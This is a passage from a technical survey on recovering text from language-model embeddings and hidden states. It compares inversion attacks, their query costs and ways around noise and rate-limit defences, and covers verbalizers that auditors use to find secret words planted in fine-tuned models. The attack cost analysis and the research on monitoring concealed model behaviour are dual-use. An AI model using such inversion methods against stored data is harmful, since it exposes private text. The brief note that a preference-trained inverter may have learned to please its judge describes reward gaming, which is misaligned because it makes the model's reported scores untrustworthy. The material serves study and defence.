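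Some of Zero2Text's BLEU-2 advantage over ALGEN and vec2text comes from the fluency of its language model. As a reference point for defences, Kim and colleagues added random noise to the PubMed vectors from text-embedding-3-small. Zero2Text still scored 9.7 on ROUGE-L and 3.5 on BLEU-2, although its output had a cosine similarity of only 0.15 to the target. Without noise, ALGEN and vec2text scored 1.9 and 2.5 on BLEU-2. A fluent language model with almost no information about the text therefore beat both on this measure, because it produces more ordinary word pairs. Zero2Text's own scores without noise were 25.6 on ROUGE-L and 18.0 on BLEU-2, well above its scores with noise, so it does recover some information from the vector.

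Replacing Zero2Text's local encoder with the larger mE5-Large-Instruct raised ROUGE-L on MS MARCO to about 29 for both OpenAI encoders, and using a larger language model also generally improved the scores. Kim and colleagues did not compare Zero2Text with ZSInvert, the most similar earlier method, so it is unclear which recovers more text from the same number of queries.

Zero2Text mostly recovers the meaning, with some names and short phrases intact. One original described BACnet as a communication protocol for building automation and the heating and ventilation industry. The reconstruction kept the name BACnet and its use in building automation, omitted heating and ventilation, and added that it was the most widely used protocol in the industry. A reader of the reconstruction couldn't tell which statements came from the stolen text. For the same vector, ALGEN produced text about a modular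 storage unit. TEIA produced fluent prose about an unrelated school programme, so garbled output does not explain TEIA's near-zero cosine similarities.

Zero2Text also restricts its output to ASCII characters, so the published version can't produce Chinese, Arabic, or the accented letters in French.

### The cost in queries

Zero2Text sent an average of 2,180 texts to the encoder for each reconstruction. The published settings give exactly this number if the query limit applies separately to each of the ten texts in the beam. The first round sends 150 candidates. The second sends up to 40 for each of the ten texts, and this limit then shrinks by a fifth per round (32, 25, 20 and so on, rounded down) but never falls below one. Over 32 rounds this adds up to 2,180. More than half of the queries are used on the first four tokens, and by the end the language model and the map determine most of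 the choices, with little checking against the encoder.

The queries contain only about 13,900 tokens in total because most of them are short. The table compares this with methods that collect pairs beforehand.

| Attack | Texts embedded in advance | Queries per reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| vec2text, as Elaasar and Lopes trained it | at least 8.8 million | about 6 |
| vec2text, as Kim and colleagues ran it | 1,000 | 3,144 |
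| ALGEN | 1,000 | 0 |
| Zero2Text | 0 | 2,180 |

The figure of 8.8 million is a minimum because vec2text's corrector also needs the embeddings of the inverter's guesses, which could double it. If each text counts as one query, Zero2Text needs fewer queries than vec2text for up to about 4,000 reconstructions. Providers usually charge by the token, which favours Zero2Text because its queries are short. At the 2023 price that Morris and colleagues paid, a thousand Zero2Text reconstructions would cost about $1.40, and embedding 8.8 million passages of 70 tokens would cost about $62. The two methods would cost the same at roughly 44,000 reconstructions.

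The price of queries therefore hardly limits either attack. vec2text also needs days of training for each commercial encoder, and in one case storing the inverter's guesses took 192 GB of disk space. An attacker who wants a rough idea of a few hundred texts has good reason to use Zero2Text, but training vec2text is the better choice for recovering the exact wording of a whole database.

### Blocking, limiting and logging queries

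Blocking queries would stop ZSInvert and Zero2Text, because queries are their only source of information about the target's coordinates. But a provider can only block queries to an encoder it keeps private. GTR-base, GTE and Qwen3-Embedding are public, so an attacker can run them on their own hardware without query limits or logs.

A quota on queries would reduce the quality of the reconstructed text. When Kim and colleagues varied the beam size and the number of candidates sent, scores rose steadily with the number of queries. By the arithmetic above, they used at least about 880 queries per text, so their tests don't show what a thief could learn from 100. Rate limits are less effective. Elaasar and Lopes ran into repeated refusals and outages while training on a commercial service, but their program waited and retried, which added at most a few hours to a run of several days.

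Zero2Text's queries would stand out in a log because they are hundreds of short texts that begin alike and differ in their last word, while vec2text's training queries would look like those of any customer embedding a large collection of web pages. The encoder's provider holds the log in both cases, so the owner of the stolen database would not see it.

A provider could also add noise to every vector it returns. The stolen vector then contains noise $\epsilon_1$, and the vector of each candidate $\hat{x}$ contains fresh noise $\epsilon_2$. If $z$ and $f(\hat{x})$ are the two clean vectors, the attacker sees the difference

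$$\big(z - f(\hat{x})\big) + (\epsilon_1 - \epsilon_2)$$

As the guess improves, the first part shrinks and the noise dominates. Wang and colleagues call this the double noise trap. For 768 numbers and a standard deviation of 0.01, the noise in the difference has a length of about 0.39, compared with 0.28 for the noise in a single vector. An attacker can average $\epsilon_2$ away by sending the same candidate repeatedly, but can't average away the noise in the stolen vector because only one copy of it exists.

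Training solves part of this problem. DAEI's noise-removing network learns from noisy vectors alone, and with it vec2text recovered most of the wording that it gets from clean vectors. However, the network needs a training collection of up to 7 million texts embedded by the target. Zero2Text was less robust to strong noise. At the strongest differential privacy setting that Kim and colleagues tried, its ROUGE-L on PubMed fell from 25.6 to about 13.6, which leaves a quarter of its lead over the rough floor. They conclude that such defences fail, but their results support this only at the weaker settings, where the score barely changed.

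### Writing without queries

An attacker who expects to lose access to the encoder can make all the queries beforehand. Xiao (2026), in *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models*, trained an inverter that doesn't query the encoder while generating text. It starts from 32 blank positions and predicts tokens for all of them at once. It can then blank out its least confident predictions and predict those tokens again, using the others as context. vec2text and Zero2Text generate text from left to right, so within a pass they can't use later words to choose earlier ones.

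The embedding $e$ enters at every layer of the network. Each layer first rescales its hidden state $h$ to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and then applies

$$\gamma(e, t) \odot \frac{h - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta(e, t)$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $h$, $t$ is the share of the process still to go, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. Small networks compute the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$ from the embedding, so a different embedding changes how the whole network behaves. For training, Xiao hid random tokens in 2 million web texts and had the network predict them from the remaining tokens and the text's embedding.

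Xiao calls the design encoder-agnostic because the same architecture fits any encoder, but the trained weights do not transfer. Xiao trained a separate model for each of three encoders, using vectors from that encoder.

In the best-known result, the inverter recovered 81.3% of tokens for Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. Xiao announced this simply as accuracy, but according to the current version of the paper, it was measured on the training texts and may not carry over to new ones. The highest rate of exact matches was 13.1%. The inverter does use the embedding, since a language model without it got only 2.1% of tokens right. But when Xiao tried one sentence in ten languages, the reconstructions for Qwen3-Embedding had an average cosine similarity of only 0.59 to the originals, the lowest of the three encoders, even though its training accuracy was the highest.

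Xiao attributes the gap between the inverter and vec2text to missing feedback. The inverter never embeds its own output, so it can't detect when a fluent sentence has the wrong vector. Xiao suggests, among other remedies, adding a correction step that uses an imitation of the target encoder. The imitation could be trained on the same 2 million pairs as the inverter, far more than the few thousand used to train TEIA's surrogate.

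## Reading several language models' hidden states with one decoder

The attacks described so far mostly start from embeddings. Auditors, and servers in split inference, usually work with hidden states instead.

A verbalizer is a language model that answers questions about a hidden state in ordinary words. For example, a researcher can ask it "What was this person's profession?", and it tries to answer from the hidden state without seeing the text. Most verbalizers can only read hidden states from the model they were built from, so researchers have tried to build one that works with several models.

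### Models that read their own hidden states

The simplest method needs no training. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) run a model on one text, copy a hidden state, and insert it into the model's run on a second prompt, replacing the hidden state of a placeholder token. The second prompt sets the task. For example, one prompt lists "Syria: Country in the Middle East" and two similar entries, then ends with the placeholder "x", so the model continues by describing what the inserted hidden state represents. Given hidden states from the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales", Vicuna 13B described a country in the United Kingdom for the first two layers, a royal title for layers 4 and 5, and Diana herself for layer 6.

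LatentQA and Activation Oracles, both described in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), train a copy of the model to answer questions about the text that produced a hidden state. LatentQA replaces a placeholder's vector near the start of the model with the hidden state, while Activation Oracles adds a rescaled hidden state to the vector already there. Training adjusts only LoRA weights, which are small matrices added to a model whose original weights stay fixed.

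In all three methods the vector goes back into the model it came from, so it has the right size and roughly the right coordinates. But every new target model needs its own verbalizer, which is as large as the target.

### Earlier attempts to cross between models

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (Zhao, He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the group behind Rep2Text, calls these earlier methods "incapable of cross-model explanations". This is wrong about Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues used to move hidden states from Vicuna 7B into Vicuna 13B, and from Pythia 6.9B into Pythia 12B. To do this, they used 10,000 text samples to fit a matrix and a constant offset by least squares, much as ALGEN does for embeddings. At the best combinations of layers, the larger model's top prediction for the next token matched the smaller model's about 70% of the time for Vicuna and 80% for Pythia.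 Vicuna 13B also generally described people and things from the 7B model's hidden states better than the 7B model did. Pythia showed no such benefit, because its larger model was already worse at the task.

Each of these pairs belongs to one model family. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) worked across families, training Qwen3-8B to read Llama-3.1-8B through a learned matrix. They trained it on features, which are directions in hidden-state space that each represent roughly one concept, such as city names. They tested it on new features and on whole hidden states, which mix many concepts.

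| Reader of Llama-3.1-8B | New features | Whole hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, matrix starting at random | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, matrix fitted beforehand | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

The two columns use different scales. The first is a language model's rating of how well the description matches a reference, and the second measures how well the description predicts which words the vector responds to. Qwen3-8B nearly matched Llama on features, but on whole hidden states it did worse than looking up the most similar training feature.

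Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own computations, but the results from their 70-billion-parameter reader suggest that much of the gap came from mismatched coordinates, which more paired data can correct. When they fitted the matrix beforehand to map the smaller model's hidden states to the larger model's for the same text, the score on whole hidden states rose from 12.6 to 33.8. Reading another model also took more training data. With 1,024 features per layer, less than 1% of the full set, Llama reached 71% of its final score on new features, while Qwen reached only 35%.

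### How the Universal Activation Verbalizer works

The Universal Activation Verbalizer (UAV) replaces the single matrix with a larger adapter and trains it on whole hidden states. The adapter turns one hidden state into 64 soft tokens, which are vectors the decoder takes as input in place of word vectors.

In the standard setup, the target is layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B, whose hidden states have 4,096 numbers, and the decoder is Qwen3-4B, whose word vectors have 2,560. The adapter's linear layer first converts the hidden state into eight vectors of 2,560 numbers. The adapter also has 64 trained query vectors, each of which takes a weighted average of the eight vectors, with more weight on those it matches best. After two rounds of averaging and further processing, the 64 resulting vectors are the soft tokens. The adapter has about 241 million parameters and serves one layer of one target.

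Training has two stages. The first updates only the adapter and keeps the decoder's weights fixed. The decoder receives the soft tokens and the question "What does this representation encode?", and must reproduce the text up to the token that the hidden state belongs to. This is ordinary text inversion, trained on about 469,000 short texts, including Wikipedia entries, scientific abstracts, news, tweets and requests to chatbots.

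In the second stage, the decoder learns to answer questions about the text. Another language model wrote the training data, about 951,000 question-answer pairs. The decoder receives the question and the soft tokens, but not the text, and trains with the usual next-word loss on the correct answer. Full training adjusts both the adapter and the decoder's LoRA weights for each target. Adapter-only transfer keeps the LoRA weights learned on one target and trains a new adapter from scratch for the next.

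All the texts have at most 64 tokens, so the results don't show how well UAV would read a hidden state that follows a long document.

### Scores with and without transfer

The test set has 1,500 questions, which ask for a fact from a Wikipedia passage, about topic or tone, or for a summary. The table gives ROUGE-L between the verbalizer's answer and a reference answer. These scores are not comparable with the ROUGE-L of reconstructed texts in earlier sections.

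| Verbalizer | Llama-3.1-8B, all | Llama-3.1-8B, facts | Qwen3-4B, all | Qwen3-4B, facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAV, target as its own decoder | 28.6 | 29.5 | 25.4 | 23.3 |
| UAV, Qwen3-4B decoder trained for Llama | 27.4 | 26.5 | – | – |
| UAV, adapter-only transfer to a Qwen3-4B decoder | 25.7 | 24.0 | 26.0 | 23.9 |
| LatentQA | 28.5 | 28.0 | 23.5 | 20.0 |
| Activation Oracles | 27.3 | 26.3 | 19.8 | 12.9 |
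| Patchscopes, adapted to questions | 7.1 | 1.7 | 6.5 | 1.8 |

Using a decoder from another model family lowered scores only slightly. For Llama, replacing its own decoder with Qwen3-4B lowered the overall score by 1.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 2.2), and adapter-only transfer lowered it by another 1.7 points. The score fell more on factual questions, from 29.5 to 26.5 with the Qwen3-4B decoder and then to 24.0 with adapter-only transfer.

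For the Qwen3-4B target, adapter-only transfer did slightly better than full training, but the comparison may be unfair. According to an appendix of *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, the original run in which Qwen3-4B decoded its own hidden states used an older training recipe with a quarter of the standard LoRA rank. The transferred decoder was tuned on Llama with the newer recipe. For both targets, the decoder tuned on Llama beat the one tuned on Qwen3-4B, so the difference may come more from the quality of the tuned decoder than from transfer.

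The evidence for reusing a tuned decoder is also narrow, since it comes from only these two cases, and in one of them the target and the decoder are the same base model. UAV also used a Qwen3-4B decoder to read Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Yi-1.5-34B, scoring 26.6, 26.9 and 29.9, but it ran the full training for each target, so the three decoders share Qwen3-4B's original weights and differ in their LoRA weights.

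With Llama as the target, increasing the size of the Qwen3 decoder from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters raised ROUGE-L from 23.9 to 29.6. Middle and late layers of Qwen3-4B were easier to read than early ones, and layer 27 was among the best of the six tested.

Word overlap is a poor guide to accuracy when answers are short. UAV answered "the Kita-ku district" when asked which part of Osaka a place was in. The correct answer was Nishinari-ku, but UAV still scored 33 points because both names contain "ku". To get a better measure, the UAV team had two language models rate 50 answers to factual questions and 50 summaries against the source text. These apparently came from Qwen3-4B reading its own hidden states. On factual questions, 64 to 70% of the answers were at least roughly on topic, but only 24 to 30% had the details mostly right. Of the summaries, 8 to 16% were at least roughly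 on topic and 4 to 6% had the details mostly right. One text reported that Syria was moving its security forces out of several places in Lebanon, but UAV's summary described Lebanese forces entering a refugee camp to keep out Palestinian refugees.

### Separating evidence from guesses

A decoder trained on almost a million questions and answers can often predict what a good answer looks like. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* measures this by comparing the full system with versions that lack some of its parts.

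The untuned decoder, given only the question, did badly, especially on facts. Adding soft tokens from an untrained adapter didn't help, and an adapter from the first training stage gave a modest improvement. The tuned decoder without soft tokens did much better than the untuned decoder on questions about topic and tone, which means part of the full system's score there reflects learned habits of answering. On facts and summaries it remained far behind the full system, so those answers depend on the hidden state.

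The tuned decoder was never trained without soft tokens, so this test may understate how well it could guess without them. A stricter control is to train the whole system on hidden states paired with the wrong texts, as the Rep2Text experiment did. The UAV paper also includes this control among its comparisons.

All the test questions concern information in the input text, which an auditor usually has already. The scores therefore measure how well UAV works as a selective text inverter. They don't show whether it could reveal something the model had inferred or was concealing, which is what an auditor would most want to know.

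### What adapter-only transfer saves

Adapter-only transfer reuses the decoder's ability to answer questions from soft tokens, but the new adapter has to learn the target's coordinates from scratch, using the target's hidden states for a large collection of known texts. It is therefore neither zero-shot nor few-shot transfer in this report's terms.

Collecting the hidden states is easy for anyone who has the target's weights. Even the full set of 469,000 texts contains at most 30 million tokens, and storing one hidden state of 4,096 numbers per text takes about 4 gigabytes at two bytes per number. A customer of a chat service can't collect hidden states, because the service returns only text. Someone who intercepts hidden states without knowing the texts can't train the adapter either, unless the model is open and they can run their own copy.

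Freezing the LoRA weights probably makes training only modestly cheaper. In the standard setup, the adapter has 241 million trainable parameters and the LoRA weights have 132 million, so freezing the latter removes only about a third of the trainable parameters. Gradients must still pass back through the whole decoder to reach the adapter. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* reports a drop from 26.5 to 11.6 GPU-hours per pass through the data in the second stage, but this comes from using a 4-billion-parameter decoder in place of a 12-billion-parameter model decoding its own hidden states. The smaller decoder would save as much with full training.

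Each adapter also covers only one layer, so reading all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B would take 32 adapters with 7.7 billion parameters in total, nearly as many as Llama itself.

The minimum number of texts needed to train a new adapter has not been tested. Patchscopes worked with 10,000 samples within one model family, and ALGEN needs about 1,000 pairs for embeddings, but both fit a single matrix. If a new adapter could learn from a few thousand texts with a tuned decoder, the method would become useful to an attacker who has only leaked pairs.

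### How often verbalizers invent details

When a verbalizer gives a wrong answer, it is hard to tell whether the information was missing from the hidden state or the decoder failed to read it. Zhao and colleagues built AVPO to make the process easier to inspect. An inverter with UAV's adapter design first reconstructs the text without being given the question. A separate model, Qwen3-32B, then answers questions from the reconstruction alone, and a person can read it to see what the answer is based on.

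After ordinary inversion training, AVPO uses preference training to teach the inverter which parts of a text matter most. The inverter writes eight reconstructions of each training text, and each gets a reward

$$R = 0.35\,G + 0.35\,D + 0.3\,A$$

Here $G$ and $D$ measure how well Qwen3-32B can answer a general and a specific question from the reconstruction, and $A$ is the F1 score for proper names and numbers. A high-reward reconstruction $z^+$ and a low-reward one $z^-$ form a pair, and training reduces

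$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(z^+ \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z^+ \mid h)} - \log\frac{\pi(z^- \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z^- \mid h)}\right]\right)$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $\pi$ is the probability that the inverter gives to a text, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability before this round of training, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The constant $\beta$, set to 0.1, controls how strongly training keeps the inverter near its earlier version. The loss falls when the inverter raises the probability of the better text relative to that of the worse one. Training only on the better texts barely helped.

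The table shows how well each system answered questions, on a scale of 0 to 100, with Qwen3-32B as the judge.

| System | Decoder | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-Small-24B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentQA | the target itself | 47.5 | 51.6 |
| UAV | Qwen3-4B | 43.9 | 43.3 |
| AVPO before preference training | Qwen3-4B | 38.9 | 41.1 |
| AVPO after preference training | Qwen3-4B | 62.4 | 63.8 |

A 4-billion-parameter decoder read a 24-billion-parameter model's hidden states better than LatentQA did using the larger model as its own decoder. This shows that a small outside decoder can work well, but it doesn't show that a trained decoder can be reused for another target, because Zhao and colleagues trained a new adapter and new LoRA weights for each combination of target and decoder.

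The size of the improvement is less certain, because Qwen3-32B supplied both the rewards in training and the scores in the test. AVPO may have learned to write text that this judge scores highly. For Llama, the average reconstruction grew from 29 to 48 words, and the share of highly repetitive outputs rose from 1.5% to 37%. Recovery of exact names and numbers declined over the rounds of training. Some of the improvement is real, though, because scores from a different judge, GPT-4.1-mini, also rose on new kinds of text. When Llama read its own hidden states, preference training raised AVPO's score for identifying the intent of harmful requests from 64 to 77, while UAV scored 66.

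The clearest evidence of invention comes from 250 one-sentence summaries of clinical notes. Llama-3.1-8B was again both target and decoder, so a mismatch between models can't explain the errors. The table gives percentages, and in the last row the model had only the question.

| System | Correct name | Invented name | Age within two years | Correct sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAV | 8 | 87 | 32 | 100 |
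| Activation Oracles | 1 | 99 | 33 | 99 |
| LatentQA | 9 | 90 | 39 | 100 |
| AVPO before preference training | 0 | 6 | 49 | 96 |
| AVPO after preference training | 3 | 10 | 27 | 70 |
| No information | 0 | 0 | 20 | 70 |

The three verbalizers that answer directly almost always gave a name, and it was almost always wrong. They were trained on questions that the text could answer, so training did little to teach them to decline. AVPO's second model could reply that the reconstruction mentioned no name. AVPO's rate of invented names was already low before preference training, so the low rate comes from splitting the task in two. Adding unanswerable questions to the training of UAV or LatentQA might have a similar effect, but Zhao and colleagues did not try this.

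Preference training also removed some correct information. Accuracy on the patient's sex fell from 96% to 70%, the same as with no information, probably because the rewards seldom depended on it. The percentages are less precise than a sample of 250 summaries would normally give, because the notes describe only ten fictitious patients.

AVPO's reconstructions also contain invented details that a count of names does not capture. One summary described a 17-year-old, Mr. Smith, with sharp chest pain. Before preference training, AVPO got the age right but gave him a sore throat, a fever and a swollen lymph node. UAV named him Paul St. John and added a mechanical heart valve. All three direct verbalizers described him as taking warfarin, a blood thinner that the summary did not mention. Natural language autoencoders add a different check, in which a second model has to rebuild the hidden state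 from the description.

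## Reusing an inverter on other layers and on fine-tuned copies

Two layers of one model, or a model and its fine-tuned copy, have much more in common than two separately trained models. Each layer builds on the output of the one before it, and fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and often changes them only slightly. An inverter trained on one might therefore work on the other without leaked pairs or a new alignment map.

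Reusing an inverter matters most to auditors, who may want to read several layers and often receive a fine-tuned copy instead of the original model. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) note in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* that training a new verbalizer for each copy would cost more than the audit itself.

### What changes between layers

In most language models, a layer doesn't replace a token's vector. It computes an update $u^{(\ell)}$ from that vector and those of earlier tokens, and adds it:

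$$h^{(\ell+1)} = h^{(\ell)} + u^{(\ell)}$$

The updates change the vector's length, its direction and what it encodes. For example, if a hidden state is (3, 0) and the next few layers add (1, 4), the result is (4, 4), which is almost twice as long and points 45 degrees away. Rescaling every vector to the same length corrects the change in length. A matrix can only partly correct the change in direction, because the updates depend on the text and so turn different vectors by different amounts. Early hidden states mostly encode the token itself, while later ones increasingly encode the surrounding text and the model's prediction of the next token.

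Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) encountered this mismatch in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They inserted hidden states from a middle-to-late layer at a model's input, where it normally receives word vectors, and the model wrote nonsense about them until it had some training on such inputs.

No published experiment appears to have trained a text inverter on one layer and run it unchanged on another. The closest evidence comes from *Information Leakage from Embedding in Large Language Models* (Wan, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), which tested two simple lookups. One picks the token whose starting vector in the model is most similar to the hidden state. The other uses the model's output vectors, which normally turn the last hidden state into a prediction of the next token. Each lookup suits one end of the model, but the paper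 applied both to layers throughout. The table shows the ROUGE-L scores.

| Layer | Llama2-7B, input table | Llama2-7B, output table | ChatGLM-6B, input table | ChatGLM-6B, output table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.2 | 0.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 5 | 59.0 | 1.7 | 96.8 | 97.5 |
| 10 | 53.1 | 1.7 | 92.2 | 93.3 |
| 15 | 50.0 | 3.0 | 89.9 | 86.6 |
| 20 | 44.4 | 8.6 | 61.0 | 72.4 |
| 25 | 34.4 | 12.2 | 53.7 | 53.2 |
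| Last | 19.1 | 17.6 | 38.7 | 39.4 |

For Llama, the input lookup gets steadily worse with depth and the output lookup gets better, as one would expect if the vectors gradually move from one set of coordinates to the other. For ChatGLM, both lookups start out perfect and decline together, so its two tables are probably very similar. In both models the input lookup gets only slightly worse over five layers, which suggests that an inverter might also work on layers close to its own. But an inverter is more complicated than a lookup and might be more sensitive to small changes.

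Llama's score of 65 at layer 0 is odd because looking up a starting vector in the table it came from should always succeed. The cause may be how Wan and colleagues joined the recovered tokens into text for scoring.

### Mapping a deep layer back to the first

The scores may fall because deep layers lose information about the input, or only because they hold it in different coordinates. Wan and colleagues' main attack, Embed Parrot, helps distinguish these explanations. It uses a network to convert a deep layer's hidden states back into the model's starting vectors, so that the input lookup works again.

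Embed Parrot consists of GPT-2 XL, an older language model with 1.5 billion parameters, between two linear layers that adjust the vector sizes. Training raises the cosine similarity between its output and the true starting vectors. The attacker, a server that runs the later layers in split inference, needs sample texts with their starting vectors and their hidden states from the chosen layer. In practice, it therefore also needs the model's early layers.

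On questions about finance, Embed Parrot raised ROUGE-L from 26 to 62–66 for layer 30 of Llama, and from 39 to 70–75 for the last layer of ChatGLM. The exact values are uncertain because Wan and colleagues print the same scores under different labels in two tables. The Llama result is about the same as the lookup's score at layer 0, so most of the decline in that model came from changed coordinates. But GPT-2 XL can also guess words from their context, and without a random floor we can't tell how much this contributed.

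Llama's average of 66 on Wikipedia text is misleading because texts of under eight tokens scored 99, while every longer group scored between 48 and 51. Wan and colleagues suggest that Llama had memorised some of the short texts. A simpler explanation is that the collection contains many blank lines and short headings, which are easy to reproduce.

Wan and colleagues trained a separate Embed Parrot for each model, on only one deep layer. They expected shallower layers to be easier but did not check. An attacker can therefore reuse the input lookup but still has to train a new map for every layer.

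### Training one reader on several layers

Similarly, the Universal Activation Verbalizer needs one adapter per layer. Activation Oracles avoid this by using the same weights for several layers. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), for example, one oracle receives hidden states from 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through a model. The prompt also includes a label for the vector's source layer, such as "Layer 18" in *Activation Oracles: simply explained*, so the oracle can learn to treat each layer differently.

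This shows that one reader can serve several layers, but not that it can read a layer it wasn't trained on. Training an oracle on more layers may not help much. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) made this change along with three others to the training, and describes the combined gain in capability as marginal.

### Natural language autoencoders

The main experiments on fine-tuned copies use natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced at Anthropic in May 2026. An autoencoder is a pair of networks in which the first compresses an input and the second restores it. Here the compressed form is ordinary text. A verbalizer writes a short description of a hidden state $h$, and a second model, the reconstructor, turns the description back into a vector $\hat{h}$. Training aims to make $\hat{h}$ as close as possible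 to $h$. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average hidden state. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always answering with the average scores 0.

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the target, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study. Training begins with summaries that Claude wrote of the text leading up to each hidden state. The verbalizer learns to write the summary from the hidden state, and the reconstructor learns to predict the hidden state from the summary. This brings FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4.

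In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each hidden state, and each earns the reward $-\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$. Training makes descriptions with higher rewards more likely, and the reconstructor keeps learning from the same descriptions. A penalty for departing from its initial style discourages the verbalizer from writing text that only the reconstructor could use. FVE reached 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered it only slightly, so the verbalizer and reconstructor had not developed much of a private code.

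Unlike LatentQA or the Universal Activation Verbalizer, this method needs no questions and answers for training. But the reward depends only on the reconstructed vector, so a false description can still be rewarded. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many false details, such as a named king or a specific source in a description of a text about Korean historical records. Broad themes were more often right, and so were claims repeated in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

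Each autoencoder works on one layer of one model, about two thirds of the way through the model's layers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released autoencoders for four open models, and two later studies tested them on fine-tuned copies of those models.

### Finding a secret word in fine-tuned copies

There was already some evidence that a reader could transfer to fine-tuned copies. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2026) found that their oracles could recover facts a model had learned through fine-tuning, even when those facts were absent from the input text. They had never trained the oracles on hidden states from fine-tuned models.

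In September 2026, Torrielli and colleagues tested the released autoencoders on 12 fine-tuned copies, three for each of the four models. Each copy was fine-tuned with LoRA to hint at a secret word (moon, ship or snow) without stating it. They ran the base model's verbalizer, unchanged, on every token of the copies' conversations and counted how often the secret word appeared in the descriptions.

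As a control, they looked separately at the user's message and the formatting around it, which were identical for all three copies of a model. They counted how often the descriptions of these tokens contained the copy's own word and how often they contained one of the other two copies' words. The table gives these counts as percentages of token positions.

| Base model | Layer | Own word, all text | Own word, identical text | Another copy's word, identical text |
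|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | 19.8 | 12.2 | 2.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 32 | 25.8 | 22.2 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 41 | 26.8 | 25.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 53 | 14.3 | 13.5 | 0.3 |

The secret word appeared in 14% to 27% of all descriptions, although it occurred in the text of only 3 of the 384 conversations. In one example, three copies of Gemma-3-12B received the same request to reveal the secret word in a single word. At the same token of that request, the verbalizer described trivia about the moon for the first copy, words associated with "ship" for the second, and vocabulary about snow and ice for the third.

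An auditor would not need a description of every token. Torrielli and colleagues also trained a simple program to pick tokens by their position in the conversation. Describing only the 5% it picked revealed the word in about 96% as many conversations as describing every token, compared with 59% for a random 5%.

These figures measure how often a known word appears. An auditor who doesn't know the word would have to pick it out of the descriptions. A word that recurs in a quarter of them would probably stand out, but Torrielli and colleagues did not report how often wrong words recurred.

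Training a reader on the copy itself may be worse than reusing one from the base model. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that oracles trained on top of such copies were bad at finding the copy's hidden word. A likely reason is that these oracles inherit the copy's training never to state that word.

### How much fine-tuning a verbalizer tolerates

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) followed in October with *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They used the same four autoencoders and 20 secret-word copies of each base model. The two teams overlap, so their studies are not fully independent.

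They first measured how well the unchanged autoencoders could reconstruct the copies' hidden states. They also measured how far fine-tuning had moved each hidden state. If $N(h)$ is a hidden state rescaled to a standard length and $d$ is its number of dimensions, the shift is

$$\text{shift} = \frac{\lVert N(h_{\text{copy}}) - N(h_{\text{base}}) \rVert^2}{d\,\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance per dimension of the base model's hidden states on ordinary sentences. A shift of 0 means that fine-tuning changed nothing, and a shift of 1 means that it moved the vector about as far as ordinary sentences typically differ from their average. The table compares ordinary sentences with prompts that ask for the secret word. It shows the median shift and the average change in FVE relative to the base model.

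| Base model | Shift, ordinary | FVE change, ordinary | Shift, secret-word prompts | FVE change, secret-word prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.088 | +0.091 | 0.300 | +0.101 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.097 | +0.045 | 0.263 | −0.019 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.101 | +0.048 | 0.516 | −0.045 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.177 | −0.075 | 0.720 | −0.309 |

For three of the four models, fine-tuning hardly hurt reconstruction. It hurt reconstruction much more for Llama's copies, especially on the prompts that fine-tuning had targeted, although their FVE was still similar to the original Qwen model's. Fine-tuning shifted Llama's hidden states the most, and a shift of a given size also hurt its autoencoder more than it hurt the others.

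The improvement for Qwen is surprising. Blasi Núñez and colleagues calculated $\sigma^2$ from the base model and used it for all the copies, so a copy whose hidden states varied less would score higher even if the verbalizer read them no better. FVE also predicts word recovery only loosely. In Torrielli and colleagues' test, Llama had the lowest recovery rate, but Qwen had the second lowest.

The Qwen autoencoder failed on a more heavily retrained model, Qwen2.5-Coder, reconstructing its hidden states too poorly to be usable. Qwen2.5-Coder comes from the same base model as Qwen2.5-7B but was trained further on more than 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code. A copy lightly trained to sound more human showed no significant loss. The limit lies somewhere between these two cases, and the study includes no other heavily retrained model. Blasi Núñez and colleagues recommend measuring the shift before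 reusing an autoencoder. This is easy for anyone with both models' weights, but Gemma-3-27B had only a small loss at a shift of 0.5, so there is no obvious threshold.

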